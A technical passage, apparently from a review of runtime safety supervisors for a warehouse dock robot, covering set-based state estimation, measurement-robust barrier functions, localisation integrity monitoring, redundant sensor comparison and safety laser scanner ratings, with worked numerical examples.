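At the dock, only the possible position nearest the edge matters, so a position error of up to 0.10 m adds 0.10 m to the threshold. With a state age of 0.2 s, the threshold becomes 1.675 m. Mitsch and colleagues also verified this kind of correction. Their rule adds the largest position error to the required distance and the largest speed error to the measured speed. If the robot reads 1.0 m/s and the reading may be 0.1 m/s too low, the braking distance is 0.605 m instead of 0.5 m. The rule assumes the errors never exceed these limits, so if an engineer enters a limit that holds 99% of the time, the guarantee is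 no more reliable than that.

When the hazard is not a straight edge, there may be no single worst state. A robot can avoid a pillar slightly to one side of its path by turning toward the other side. But if the position error is too large to tell which side the pillar is on, neither turn is safe in every possible state, and the robot can only brake.

One way to compute S is set-based estimation, which repeats two steps. The first moves every possible state forward according to the robot's commands and adds the largest possible disturbance. The second removes the states that are inconsistent with the new measurement. Suppose a robot is between 2.00 m and 2.20 m from the edge and drives between 0.07 m and 0.08 m towards it. The robot is then between 1.92 m and 2.13 m away. If localisation reports 1.90 m with an error of at most 0.05 m, only distances from 1.92 m to 1.95 m fit both ranges. This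 set is 3 cm wide, whereas the measurement alone allowed a 10 cm range.

Without the second step, the set keeps growing, and *Resilient Set-based State Estimation for Linear Time-Invariant Systems Using Zonotopes* (2022) notes that it becomes very conservative over time. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) points out that the second step can also leave an empty set if a measurement contradicts the motion model. An empty set is valuable to a supervisor because it proves that some assumed limit is false. The sensor may be faulty, or the wheels may have slipped.

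The method extends to sensors that may report anything. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, assume that an attacker controls at most a given number of sensors. A state is plausible if it fits the data from all but that many sensors, and the system must stay safe from every plausible state. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) adds bounded noise, which turns the plausible points into regions. Suppose three position sources put the edge at 2.00 m, 2.02 m and 1.20 m, each with an error of at most 0.05 m when working correctly. If at most one source can be wrong, it must be the third. If two can be wrong, any of the three may be the only correct one, and the supervisor has to act as if the edge were 1.15 m away.

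### Barrier functions with measurement error

A barrier filter can allow for errors by adding a margin to its inequality. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, introduced a version that evaluates h at the estimated state x̂ and requires, in its simplest form,

ḣ(x̂, u) − (p + q‖u‖) ≥ −γh(x̂).

The margin has a part p that does not depend on the command and a part q‖u‖ that grows with the size of the command. For the dock robot, ḣ = −2av − 2vu, so a speed error of e can change ḣ by up to 2ae + 2e|u|. The first term belongs in p and the second in q‖u‖. Errors in h also go into p. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, combined this margin with sets computed from a fallback manoeuvre, and tried the combination on a Segway with a stereo camera.

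If the errors are too large, there may be no command that satisfies the inequality. For the dock robot, this can happen when the possible speed error is larger than the speed. The supervisor then cannot determine whether the robot is rolling forwards or backwards, and more braking raises the margin faster than it raises ḣ. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a different inequality that keeps the robot inside the original set when errors are small, but only inside an enlarged set when they are large. At a dock, the enlarged set may extend beyond the edge, so engineers would have to draw the original boundary further back. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) starts from the fallback's predicted path and subtracts an error allowance at each point along it. It proves that a safe command exists as long as the estimate stays inside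 the reduced set, even with limited motor power.

### Bounding the error of a camera network

All these methods need a limit on the error, which a neural network that estimates position from images doesn't provide. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) computes one while the system runs. The method assumes that an attacker or noise has changed each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. A verification tool calculates limits on what the network could have output for any original image within that range of the received one. The supervisor widens these limits by the network's largest error on clean images, which gives a box that contains the true state.

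The filter passes the controller's command if the next state is recoverable from every state in the box, under every allowed disturbance. Otherwise it sends the command with the best worst-case outcome. The theorem holds even when part of the box lies outside the recoverable set, which can happen if the uncertainty suddenly grows. It requires a single direction of control that is safe for every state in the box that is near the boundary. Braking meets this condition at the dock edge, but no direction meets it at the pillar, because some of the possible states require a left turn and others a right turn.

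In simulation, an aircraft taxied at 5 m/s along a runway that extended 10 m to each side of the centre line, using an 8 × 16 pixel camera image. Without the filter, an attack on the image steered the aircraft off the runway. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway, as did all 100,000 sampled trajectories that fitted the measurements, although the box extended past the runway's edge for about 3 m. Each step took about 0.032 s to compute, with 0.1 s available.

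Rober and colleagues also compared their filter, GUARDIAN, with robust barrier functions on a system with one state variable. With moderate errors, an adaptive version of the barrier method broke the safety limit, while two other versions were safe but more cautious than GUARDIAN. With twice the error, the measurement-robust version encountered optimisation problems that had no solution. The test was small and they chose the problem themselves. They also acknowledge that the other methods were not designed to handle attacks.

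The proof holds only if both of its limits hold. Engineers set the limit on the network's error for clean images by calibration after training, so the error may exceed it on a new floor or in different lighting. The pixel limit covers faint changes across the whole image, but not a sticker or a dirty lens, which changes a few pixels completely. Real robot cameras also produce far more than 128 pixels, and the reachability calculation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

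### A cloud of possible positions

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) replaces strict limits with probabilities. It represents the robot's position with a particle filter, a cloud of thousands of guesses that moves with the robot and is reweighted after each measurement. Between measurements, the safety filter makes the smallest change to the command that keeps slightly more than a fraction 1 − r of the particles out of the unsafe region. A statistical method called conformal prediction then guarantees that the true state stays out with probability at least 1 − r. The guarantee holds only if the particles are independent samples from the correct distribution, which is only approximately true of any finite cloud, and if the safety filter's optimisation always has a solution.

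Over M measurements the guarantee falls to (1 − r)^M, provided that no measurement update turns a safe cloud into an unsafe one. For a simulated robot that could find its position only by bumping into walls, Vahs and colleagues had to set r = 0.1, because with a stricter value the robot would not have moved from its starting position. At five measurements a second for up to ten seconds, the guarantee can fall to 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The robot avoided the unsafe region in 87% to 97% of simulated runs, depending on the settings, so here the simulations are much better evidence of safety than the proof.

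A 99% guarantee over those ten seconds would need r of about 0.0002 and at least 5,000 particles. That is feasible, since they ran 8,000 particles on a real floating robot. Over an eight-hour shift at the same rate, the same guarantee would need about 14 million.

Another of their simulations shows that a safety filter can keep a robot from reaching its goal when its position is uncertain. The robot could measure only its distance from an antenna. Without a filter, it avoided the unsafe region in 37% of 100 runs and reached its goal in 53%. With the filter, it avoided the unsafe region in 98% of runs but reached its goal in only 5%, because the cloud of possible positions was usually too spread out for the robot to pass. When they added a controller that first moved the robot to where its measurements were better, it reached the goal in 95% of runs and still avoided the unsafe region in 98%.

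### Controllers that try again

Learned controllers often generate many candidate commands and can submit another when the supervisor refuses one. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a draft preprint with no experiments, shows that trying many commands can get an unsafe one past a check that is reliable for each command on its own.

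Suppose the check is statistical, such as a learned critic or a set of random simulations, and wrongly admits an unsafe command with probability α. If the controller submits k unsafe candidates and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − α)^k.

If a supervisor's test wrongly accepts each unsafe command with probability α = 0.05, and the errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 0.40 for ten unsafe candidates and 0.92 for fifty. A controller can cause this without being malicious if it keeps proposing different commands. If the errors always occur together, retrying does not raise the chance above α. If nothing is known about how the errors depend on one another, the worst case for k candidates is kα, or 0.50 for ten. A single unsafe command also gets ten chances to pass in half a second if the supervisor repeats a noisy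 test every 0.05 s with independent errors.

The remedy is to certify a set of commands before looking at any proposal, then let the controller choose any command in the set. Wan and colleagues prove that, for the worst possible controller, the probability of an unsafe command getting through equals the probability that the certified set contains one. The worst controller picks an unsafe command whenever the set contains one, but if there are none, even a controller that knows the true state and all the sensor noise can do no harm. Here "unsafe" means that the command lacks a proof of safety, so some of these commands would actually be harmless.

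For a whole run, they bound the probability of breaking a safety rule by

Γ + Σε_t + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the set S, ε_t is the probability that the calculation at step t certifies a command that is not safe everywhere in S, and η is the remaining risk in the design-time proof, for example that the fallback fails. If the calculation is deterministic and correct, every ε_t is zero, leaving Γ + η. This is a good reason to keep statistics out of the check and use them only in the state estimate. Barrier filters with an exactly known state already work this way, since their inequality defines a set of allowed commands, and retrying gains nothing against them.

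Γ is easy to get wrong. If S combines separate 95% intervals for 13 independent quantities, it contains the true state only 51% of the time. The risk of error also adds up across checks. The dock robot's supervisor makes 576,000 checks in an eight-hour shift, so keeping the total risk to one in a thousand allows a risk of less than two in a billion per check. Wan and colleagues recommend statistical methods that cover the whole run at once.

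### States that look alike

A second theorem in the preprint limits what any check can achieve. Take two loading bays that look almost the same to the robot's sensors. A lorry stands at one, and the robot may drive straight in. The other is empty and ends in a drop. Let

- α be the probability of certifying an unsafe command at the empty bay,
- β be the probability of refusing to let the robot drive in at the bay with the lorry,
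- δ be the difference between the sensor readings at the two bays, from 0 if they follow the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap.

Then α + β + δ ≥ 1.

At the bay with the lorry, the supervisor admits the command with probability 1 − β. The supervisor decides from the readings alone, so this probability can be at most δ lower at the empty bay. It therefore admits the command there with probability at least 1 − β − δ, and every such admission is an error that counts towards α.

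With δ = 0.1 and a supervisor that wrongly refuses 5% of safe entries, the false admission rate is at least 85%. Lowering it to one in a thousand means refusing about 90% of safe entries. To achieve both a 5% refusal rate and a false admission rate of one in a thousand, the sensors need a δ of at least 0.949. Taking more measurements can help, but not if the readings are exactly alike. For a standard model with random noise, the upper limit on δ grows only with the square root of the number of measurements, so a hundred readings raise that limit at most tenfold.

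The theorem shows only that no check can settle the question from the same readings. Safe operation is still possible. The warehouse can put a barrier across the empty bay so that the dangerous state cannot occur. The robot can stop, or it can restrict itself to commands that are safe at both bays, such as creeping up to a line in front of them. It could also carry a sensor that detects the lorry.

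### The assumptions on a real robot

The controller stops mattering for safety only under conditions that a real robot may not meet. The first is that nothing bypasses the supervisor. Separate virtual machines, like those of Nesti and colleagues, help ensure this. If a robot's programs share one message bus, any of them might be able to send a motor command unless the engineers prevent it.

The condition also covers the information the supervisor uses. A supervisor that skips its check when the controller reports high confidence has a bypass, as Wan and colleagues note, because a bad controller can always report high confidence. Less obviously, if the controller's network produces the list of nearby people and the supervisor reads the same list, the certified set depends on an unverified component. The list may safely shrink the set by including a person who isn't there, but it must never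 enlarge the set by omitting a real person.

The proof also assumes a single gate in front of the motors. The dock robot can meet this assumption because it only drives. A robot with an arm may have separate supervisors for its wheels and arm, and Wan and colleagues say their risk calculation would have to be redone for several gates.

The hardest condition is that the limit on Γ must hold for every possible controller. The controller decides where the robot drives, which affects how good the measurements are. A retrained controller might often drive down a long, featureless aisle where localisation is poor. Strict error limits still hold there if they are true everywhere in the warehouse, but a statistical limit calibrated on the old controller's routes may not. With a statistical limit, engineers can leave the supervisor's code alone after retraining, but they have to check again that the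 position errors stay within the limit on the new routes.

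## Error analysis of redundant localisation

To justify a position error limit, such as 10 cm, engineers need to know how the robot finds its position, how that can go wrong, and which errors a second source of position data would reveal.

### How a robot finds its position

Many indoor robots rely on lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure distances in many directions. In scan matching, software then searches for the position on the map that best fits these distances. One common method, iterative closest point, pairs each measured point with the nearest surface on the map, shifts the estimated position to shrink the gaps, and repeats until the estimate settles.

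Lidar distances are usually accurate. Rife and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns*, analysed repeated measurements from two stationary lidars, one in an Oxford courtyard and one in a Virginia car park. Along a beam that hit a flat wall, the distances had a standard deviation of 2 cm. But a beam has some width, so it can hit two surfaces, and the sensor may report the distance to either. Of thirty measurements through a window, three apparently came from the pane and the rest from the room behind it. Repeated measurements along beams through trees differed by up to 2 m. Glass doors and wire-mesh cages could cause the same problem in a warehouse.

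Scan matching can also fail when every measured distance is correct. In a long, smooth aisle, the scan looks the same at every point along the aisle. Lidar can then measure the robot's distance from the side walls but not from the dock, a condition known as degeneracy. Other systems match landmarks such as pillars or reflectors, and can mistake one for another. *Analytical and Empirical Navigation Safety Evaluation of a Tightly Integrated Lidar/IMU* describes such incorrect association as a well-known fault. If a robot confuses two identical racks 3 m apart, its position estimate is wrong by 3 m. Neural networks can also do the matching, but *Characterizing Perspective Error in Voxel-Based Lidar Scan Matching* (2024) warns that they bring a risk of rare, unforeseen faults.

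Other ways of finding a position have different weaknesses:

- **Wheel odometry** adds up the turns of the wheels. If the wheels lock and slide on a wet floor, the robot moves further than the odometry records.
- **Inertial sensing** adds up measured accelerations and rotations. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² shifts the position by only 0.5 cm after one second, but by 18 m after a minute.
- **Radio beacons** give distances from the travel time of a signal, which covers 0.30 m in a billionth of a second. If a metal rack blocks the direct path, the receiver may measure a longer, reflected one.
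- **Satellite positioning** also uses travel times and has the same trouble with reflections. It rarely works indoors.

Localisation methods fail for different reasons, so engineers combine them. Inertial sensing can track a robot's position through a short stretch of featureless aisle, and lidar corrects the drift afterwards.

### Integrity monitoring

Nayak and Barth (2025), in *The Role of Integrity Monitoring in Connected and Automated Vehicles*, define positioning integrity as the trust that users can place in a navigation system's performance. Aviation's classic method for deciding when a pilot may rely on a satellite position, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, checks whether the satellite signals agree with one another. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate three coordinates and its own clock error. A fifth lets it detect that one signal is wrong, and a sixth lets it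 find the faulty one by leaving out each satellite in turn. *A survey of GNSS receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (2025) lists shipping, railways and autonomous driving among the method's other uses.

The alert limit is the largest position error that a task can tolerate. Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds this limit without a warning. The system can't measure its own error, so it calculates a protection level, a bound that the error exceeds only with a stated small probability. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the system must not rely on the position estimate.

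The dock robot's alert limit changes as it drives. SOTER's supervisor needed 1.275 m at full speed, so a robot 2.5 m from the edge can tolerate an error of 1.225 m. At 1.5 m it can tolerate only 0.225 m. With a protection level of 0.3 m, it would have to slow down before it got that close.

*Quantifying Robot Localization Safety* (Abdul Hafez, Duenas Arana and colleagues, 2020) applies integrity risk to robots that navigate by landmarks and compares two consistency tests. The chi-squared test divides each difference between measurement and estimate by its expected size, sums the squares, and raises an alarm if the total is too large. Solution separation recalculates the position without a suspect measurement and checks how much the estimate changes.

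Either test can miss a position error when landmarks are evenly spaced. Suppose reflectors stand 0.5 m apart along a wall and the robot's predicted position is 0.3 m too far forward. If the software matches each reflection to the nearest mapped reflector, it picks the wrong one every time. All the matches then agree on a position 0.5 m from the true one, and only the end of the row could reveal the mistake.

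Abdul Hafez, Joerger and Spenko (2024), in *Quantifying mobile robot localization safety for an EKF-based SLAM estimator*, studied this risk for simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which the robot builds a map while locating itself on it. They combined a chi-squared test with nearest-neighbour matching, and found that wrong matches could badly degrade the position estimate in ways that only the integrity risk predicted. More landmarks made the robot safer until they were too dense for it to tell apart, so adding reflectors to a warehouse wall may make a robot less safe.

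Estimates of the risk of wrong matches can also be too pessimistic, which leads a supervisor to make more false stops. *Data Association Using Innovation Projections for Landmark-Based Localization* (Joerger, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the researchers' earlier bound on this risk, which they considered overly conservative, with a tighter one.

### Comparing two positions

Suppose the dock robot calculates its distance from the edge once with lidar and once with radio beacons. Without a fault, the lidar distance has a standard deviation of 0.05 m and the beacon distance 0.10 m. If their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the difference between the distances has a standard deviation of

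√(0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.112 m.

The supervisor stops the robot if the two distances differ by more than a threshold. A threshold of 0.37 m, which is 3.29 standard deviations of the difference for a healthy pair, gives a false alarm in 0.1% of comparisons.

A lidar fault of exactly 0.37 m triggers the alarm only half the time, because noise is as likely to hide it as to expose it. For the test to catch a fault in 99.9% of comparisons, the fault must exceed the threshold by a further 3.09 standard deviations:

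(3.29 + 3.09) × 0.112 m = 0.71 m.

The supervisor should therefore add 0.71 m to its required distance from the edge. At full speed, this raises the threshold for braking from 1.275 m to 1.99 m with a fresh state, or 2.29 m with one 0.2 s old. Even when almost stationary, the robot has to keep about 0.72 m from the edge. A robot that has to drive up to the edge and load lorries needs better sensors. If both sources had a standard deviation of 0.02 m, the margin would be 0.18 m.

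The 0.71 m also covers the lidar's ordinary noise. The lidar's error equals its difference from the beacon distance plus the beacons' error. Without an alarm, this difference is at most 0.37 m. Healthy beacons err by more than 0.31 m in the dangerous direction only once in a thousand comparisons. The lidar's error therefore stays below 0.68 m with at least 99.9% probability, whatever fault the lidar has.

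The supervisor makes twenty checks a second, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check would stop the robot about every 50 seconds, or 576 times in an eight-hour shift, if errors were independent from one check to the next. To reduce this to one false alarm per shift, engineers would have to raise the threshold to 0.53 m and the margin to 0.88 m. Real errors tend to persist for many checks, which makes false alarms fewer but longer. Engineers could instead require three disagreements in a row, but this would delay braking by two decision periods, in which the robot travels 15 cm at full speed.

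These figures depend heavily on the assumed noise. If the beacons' standard deviation is really 0.15 m, the same test gives false alarms in 2% of comparisons and misses 1.4% of 0.71 m faults, fourteen times the intended rate. The noise may also not be normally distributed. According to *Fault Detection Algorithm for Gaussian Mixture Noises* (2025), conventional fault detectors usually assume normal noise, which limits their usefulness on real systems. The paper instead uses a mixture of several normal distributions, which can describe beacons that are usually accurate but occasionally pick up a reflection.

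### Errors that both positions share

The calculation also assumes that the two errors are independent. Let the true distance be x, the independent errors e₁ and e₂, and let both measurements also contain the same error c. Then the measured distances are

x + c + e₁ and x + c + e₂,

and their difference is e₁ − e₂. The shared error has cancelled out. If c is one metre, the alarm is no more likely than if c is zero.

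The most obvious cause is a wrong map. It can introduce errors into position estimates from lidar and cameras, and also from radio beacons if the installer took their coordinates from the same drawing. Even a perfect estimate of the robot's position would not correct a wrong coordinate for the dock edge. The supervisor calculates the distance by subtracting the robot's position from the edge's, so if the edge's position is recorded only once, the distance has no redundancy against an error in that record.

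A shared clock that makes every measurement look 0.1 s too young gives both sources the same error, which is 15 cm at full speed. The error disappears when the robot is parked, so a test at standstill will not find it. A calibration error can also affect both sources. If the lidar and camera share a bracket and a collision pushes it back 5 cm, both position estimates will be 5 cm behind the robot's true position.

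Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the BIM*, give an example of a map error that no amount of similar data can resolve. A BIM, or building information model, is a digital model of a building as designed. The example compares two cases. In the first, the builders put a room 20 cm from where the model has it, and the robot's estimate of its own position is correct. In the second, the room is in the right place and the robot's estimate is 20 cm off. If the robot sees only that room, the scan and the position estimate are identical in both cases. The uncertainty that a localisation program reports doesn't help, since the program calculated it on the assumption that the map was correct.

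The robot can detect a shared error only with a measurement that does not depend on the shared part. Zhang and colleagues keep their odometry separate from the building model for this reason. In the warehouse, engineers could use a tape to measure 3 m back from the real edge and fix a magnetic strip to the floor there. Each time the robot crosses the strip, it can check that its calculated distance to the edge is 3 m, which also tests the mapped position of the edge. If engineers know a limit on the shared error, such as 5 cm for the bracket, they can add that limit to the margin instead.

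### Adding a third source

If lidar puts the robot 3.0 m from the edge and the beacons put it 2.0 m away, at least one source is wrong, but the robot can't tell which from these two readings alone. If a camera gives 2.1 m, the lidar is probably faulty. The robot could exclude the lidar and continue, or use the median of all three readings, which here is 2.1 m. With at most one faulty source, the median always lies between the two healthy readings or equals one of them, so the robot doesn't have to identify the fault.

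Two sources may be enough to keep the dock robot safe because it can stop whenever they disagree. A third source mainly prevents unnecessary stops. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so it needs a third source more than the robot does.

Voting fails if the majority shares an error. Suppose lidar and the camera both use a map that puts the edge a metre too far away. They estimate the distance to the edge as 3.0 m and 3.1 m, while beacons, whose positions engineers surveyed from the real edge, give the correct 2.0 m. The vote rejects the beacons and the robot keeps moving. Comparing only lidar and the beacons would have stopped the robot when they disagreed, so adding the camera made it less safe in this case.

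Zhang and colleagues tested how often a robot can name the cause of a disagreement. Their method considers three explanations: the robot's position is wrong, one wall has moved, or a whole room has moved. It names one only if the measurements rule out the others. In 7,200 simulated cases where the fault was detectable but the geometry did not reveal its cause, the method gave 120 answers, one of them wrong. A version that had to name a cause whenever it detected a fault was wrong in 51% of its answers. In 5,600 cases where the geometry did reveal the cause, the original method gave 5,574 answers, all correct. In a real laboratory room, it correctly identified all eight inserted faults that should have been identifiable.

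Zhang and colleagues designed the simulations carefully, fixing the specification before running them. But the method considers only one fault at a time, so we can conclude little from the results about two simultaneous faults. The robot also keeps moving while it waits for more evidence. In one set of simulations, it drove a median of 8 m between detecting a disagreement and explaining it. If it is two metres from a dock edge, it should therefore brake first and explain the disagreement later.

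### Protection levels on real robots

The 0.71 m margin is the same everywhere, but lidar is more accurate in some places than others. A protection level that the robot recalculates as it drives can account for this, but it is hard to compute. *Spherical Grid-Based IMU/Lidar Localization and Uncertainty Evaluation Using Signal Quantization* notes that iterative closest point does not allow reliable prediction of its uncertainty.

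*Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses set-based estimation to bound the error in a robot's estimated position. The system tracks the robot's movement from its starting point with lidar and inertial sensors. It assumes a maximum error for each laser distance and angle, and calculates how far these errors could shift the result of iterative closest point. This gives an ellipsoid of possible positions. The inertial sensors give a second ellipsoid, and the system computes a third, called the protection level, that encloses the overlap of the first two.

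They tested it on public recordings with accurate reference positions and counted how often the bound contained the true position. For comparison, they used the uncertainty estimates of other systems, including PALoc and FAST-LIO2, to draw regions that should contain the true position 99.73% of the time. The table gives average coverage, using the best of three noise settings for each of the other systems.

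| Recordings | Zhu and colleagues | PALoc | FAST-LIO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2DGR, wheeled robot, 10 runs | 100% | 73.8% | 0.05% |
| NTU VIRAL, drone, 9 runs | 100% | 47.4% | 0% |
| SubT-MRS, difficult conditions, 5 runs | 100% | 39.1% | 0% |

FAST-LIO2's coverage was near zero because it greatly underestimated its own uncertainty. Yet on the drone recordings it had the smallest average error of all the systems, 8.4 cm against 13.3 cm for Zhu and colleagues' own. An engineer who chose a localisation system by average error alone could therefore end up with one whose stated uncertainty is useless to a supervisor.

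The new bounds also had 100% coverage in three outdoor runs with a wheeled robot and three indoor runs with a different type of lidar. In three walks with a four-legged robot, Zhu and colleagues checked the bound only at the end of each walk, when the robot had returned to its starting point. The bound covered the error each time.

The bound's width matters as well as its coverage, because a bound a kilometre wide would also achieve full coverage. In the indoor runs, the average width was 1.785 m, compared with 3.392 m for PALoc at a setting that also achieved full coverage. If the bound is centred on the estimate, it extends about 0.89 m each way, about three times the average error of 0.28 m. This would raise the dock robot's braking threshold at full speed to 2.17 m. The bound describes movement relative to the start, so engineers would also have to add any error in the starting position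 and in the mapped edge.

The system checks for degeneracy, meaning directions in which the scan barely constrains the position, and in those directions it relies on the inertial prediction alone. When Zhu and colleagues switched this feature off, average coverage on SubT-MRS fell from 100% to 51%, and in a long corridor it fell to zero. The guarantee therefore depends on the system recognising a featureless aisle, which it does using thresholds that engineers have to choose.

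It also depends on the assumed limits for sensor error. Zhu and colleagues took these from manufacturers' specifications and separate calibration tests, then enlarged them. They estimated some smaller terms in the calculation by random sampling, so those estimates are not strictly proven. The glass and foliage in Rife and Li's recordings are a bigger concern. An error limit of a few centimetres does not cover a beam that passes through a window and reflects off something in the room behind it, so the system has to recognise and discard such measurements.

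Rife and Li consider the distribution of lidar errors an open research problem. The review *Toward high-integrity roadway applications of georeferenced lidar positioning* by Rife, Khanafseh and colleagues (2025) covers integrity for systems that use lidar to find a position in map coordinates. Zhang and colleagues report that it compares three architectures. Engineers need a credible model of lidar errors to calculate a very small integrity risk, whichever architecture they choose.

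### What a test drive can show

A short test can prove that a bound is wrong. For example, a ten-minute drive is long enough if the region is supposed to contain the true position 99.73% of the time but misses it for most of the drive.

Showing that an error bound is right takes far longer than showing that it is wrong. If there are no failures in n independent trials, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Zhu and colleagues' bounds contained the true position throughout 30 runs. If each run counts as one trial, the bounds might still fail in up to one run in ten. Each run contains many measurements, but they come from the same building, sensor and route, so they are not independent trials.

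For a risk of one failure in ten million hours, the same rule requires 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years of driving. A thousand robots working day and night would need more than three years, and any change to the software or sensors during that time might invalidate the result.

Engineers therefore divide the risk into parts that they can measure or calculate separately. For example, they might find from a fleet's records that the lidar position has a serious fault once in 1,000 hours. If the comparison with the beacons misses one in 1,000 of these faults, one fault goes undetected every million hours on average. Engineers can test the comparison by adding errors to recorded data, without waiting for real faults.

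But if one fault in a hundred has a cause that affects both sources equally, such as a wrong map, the comparison misses all of these faults, however sensitive it is. This adds one undetected fault per 100,000 hours, ten times as many as all other undetected faults combined. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one fault in a hundred has a shared cause, engineers would need records of about 300 faults, none with a shared cause. At one fault per 1,000 hours, that takes 300,000 hours of operation, or a year for a hundred robots that each work 3,000 hours a year.

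## Failure data and tests of redundant obstacle sensing

The dock robot measures its distance to people directly, so an error in its map position does not affect that measurement. The danger is that its sensors miss someone, either because a sensor has broken or because a working sensor cannot detect that person. Published ratings cover broken sensors much better than they cover people whom working sensors cannot detect.

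### What makes a laser scanner safety-rated

A safety laser scanner measures distances in the same way as an ordinary lidar, but it must also detect internal faults such as a failing laser and stop the machine. An ordinary lidar with that fault may report an occupied aisle as empty.

Engineers program a protective field, an area around the robot that must stay clear. If an object enters it, the scanner triggers a stop through its safety outputs, as Dold's *Laser scanner* explains. These outputs carry a voltage while the field is clear and lose it when the robot must stop, so a broken wire also stops the robot. An output stuck on would be dangerous, so a scanner from the sensor maker SICK tests for this fault, according to its manual. At regular intervals, it switches each output off for at most 0.3 ms and checks that the voltage disappears. The machine must ignore pulses this short.

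The scanner also has a guaranteed maximum response time. An ordinary camera may react just as fast on average, but it has no such guarantee. The SICK manual gives the scanner's response time as n × 40 ms + 10 ms, where n is the number of scans the device evaluates before it reacts. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ series* lists 60 ms for two scans and 480 ms for sixteen. Using more scans helps filter out dust and so reduces false stops. But a robot at 1.5 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s approach each other at 3.1 m/s, so they get 1.30 m closer during the extra 0.42 s.

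The latest edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's scanner standard, IEC 61496-3 (IEC, 2025), requires tests with single faults in the electronics, interfering light, difficult backgrounds and laser light that arrives by several paths. The drafting group recommended independent expert review because it considered the technology very complex, and it regarded devices as unsuitable for safety use unless someone could establish high confidence in them.

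### Performance levels and integrity levels

ISO 13849 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL), from 1 to 4. As Electronic Specifier notes, such grades rest on the rate of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to work when someone needs it. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the bands are:

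| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | SIL 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | SIL 3 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | SIL 4 |

Engineers choose the required performance level (PL) based on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they can avoid it. A heavy robot that shares an aisle with people all day needs PL d if they can usually get out of its way, and PL e if they rarely can.

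According to Hokuyo's *The standards for safety LiDAR*, a certified safety laser scanner must reach PL d and SIL 2 and meet IEC 61496. Manufacturers also sell devices with lower safety ratings, and SICK's *Safety technology in manufacturing* mentions protective fields at PL d or PL b. A PL b device may fail dangerously up to a hundred times as often as a PL d device.

The product catalogue DirectIndustry lists a PL d scanner with 9 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 1,270 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 3,000 hours a year would have one every 3.7 years. The failure rate alone would put the scanner in the PL e band, but each level also has requirements for the design and software.

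Manufacturers calculate these rates from the failure rates of components and the proportion of faults that the self-tests catch. Confirming such a low rate by observation would take over 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. The calculation is credible for worn-out lasers and stuck outputs, because engineers have long records of how such parts fail. It does not cover cases where a scanner with no fault fails to detect a person.

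### What a working scanner can miss

Most safety scanners measure in a single horizontal plane. In *Safe Control of Manufacturing Vehicles Research Towards Standard Test Methods* (2012), Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues tested an automated vehicle at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with its safety scanner 10 cm above the floor. A scanner at that height can detect ankles and pallets but not a tabletop, a raised fork or a load hanging from a crane, so the robot may drive its upper half into them. It also cannot detect a dock edge, because its beams pass over the drop.

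Dark surfaces reflect little light, and both the Keyence scanner and the one listed on DirectIndustry are rated only for objects with a reflectivity of at least 1.8%. The Keyence scanner is also rated only for objects moving at up to 1.6 m/s, which is slower than a running person.

Glass lets most of a scanner's light through, so the scanner can miss it. Rife and Li's lidar apparently detected a pane in only one scan in ten. At that rate, a scanner that needed two hits in a row would detect the pane in only 1% of pairs of consecutive scans. They used an ordinary lidar and a single beam, so the figure for a safety scanner may differ, but warehouses should still mark or fence glass doors.

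Very shiny surfaces cause the opposite problem. When the NIST vehicle drove towards a shiny flat plate, it repeatedly stopped and started because the scanner measured the plate as much closer than it was. Manufacturers told Bostelman and colleagues that strong reflections blind the scanner, and that the standards require it to shut down when this happens. They suggested tilting the sensor or dulling the surface. The failure is safe, but staff will be tempted to shrink the protective field of a robot that keeps stopping in front of polished metal.

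IEC 61496-3 does not cover outdoor use. This matters at a loading dock, where low sun, rain or fog may reach an indoor robot when the door is open.

### The distance to a walking person

For industrial robots, the protective separation distance is the shortest permitted distance between a person and any dangerous moving part, as *Safe physical HRI* (2019) explains. The formula comes from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports is now part of the main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218:2025. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give it as

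S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Suppose the dock robot's reaction time is 0.3 s, made up of 0.2 s of state age and two decision periods. Braking from 1.5 m/s takes another 1.5 s.

| Term | Meaning | Dock robot at full speed |
|---|---|---|
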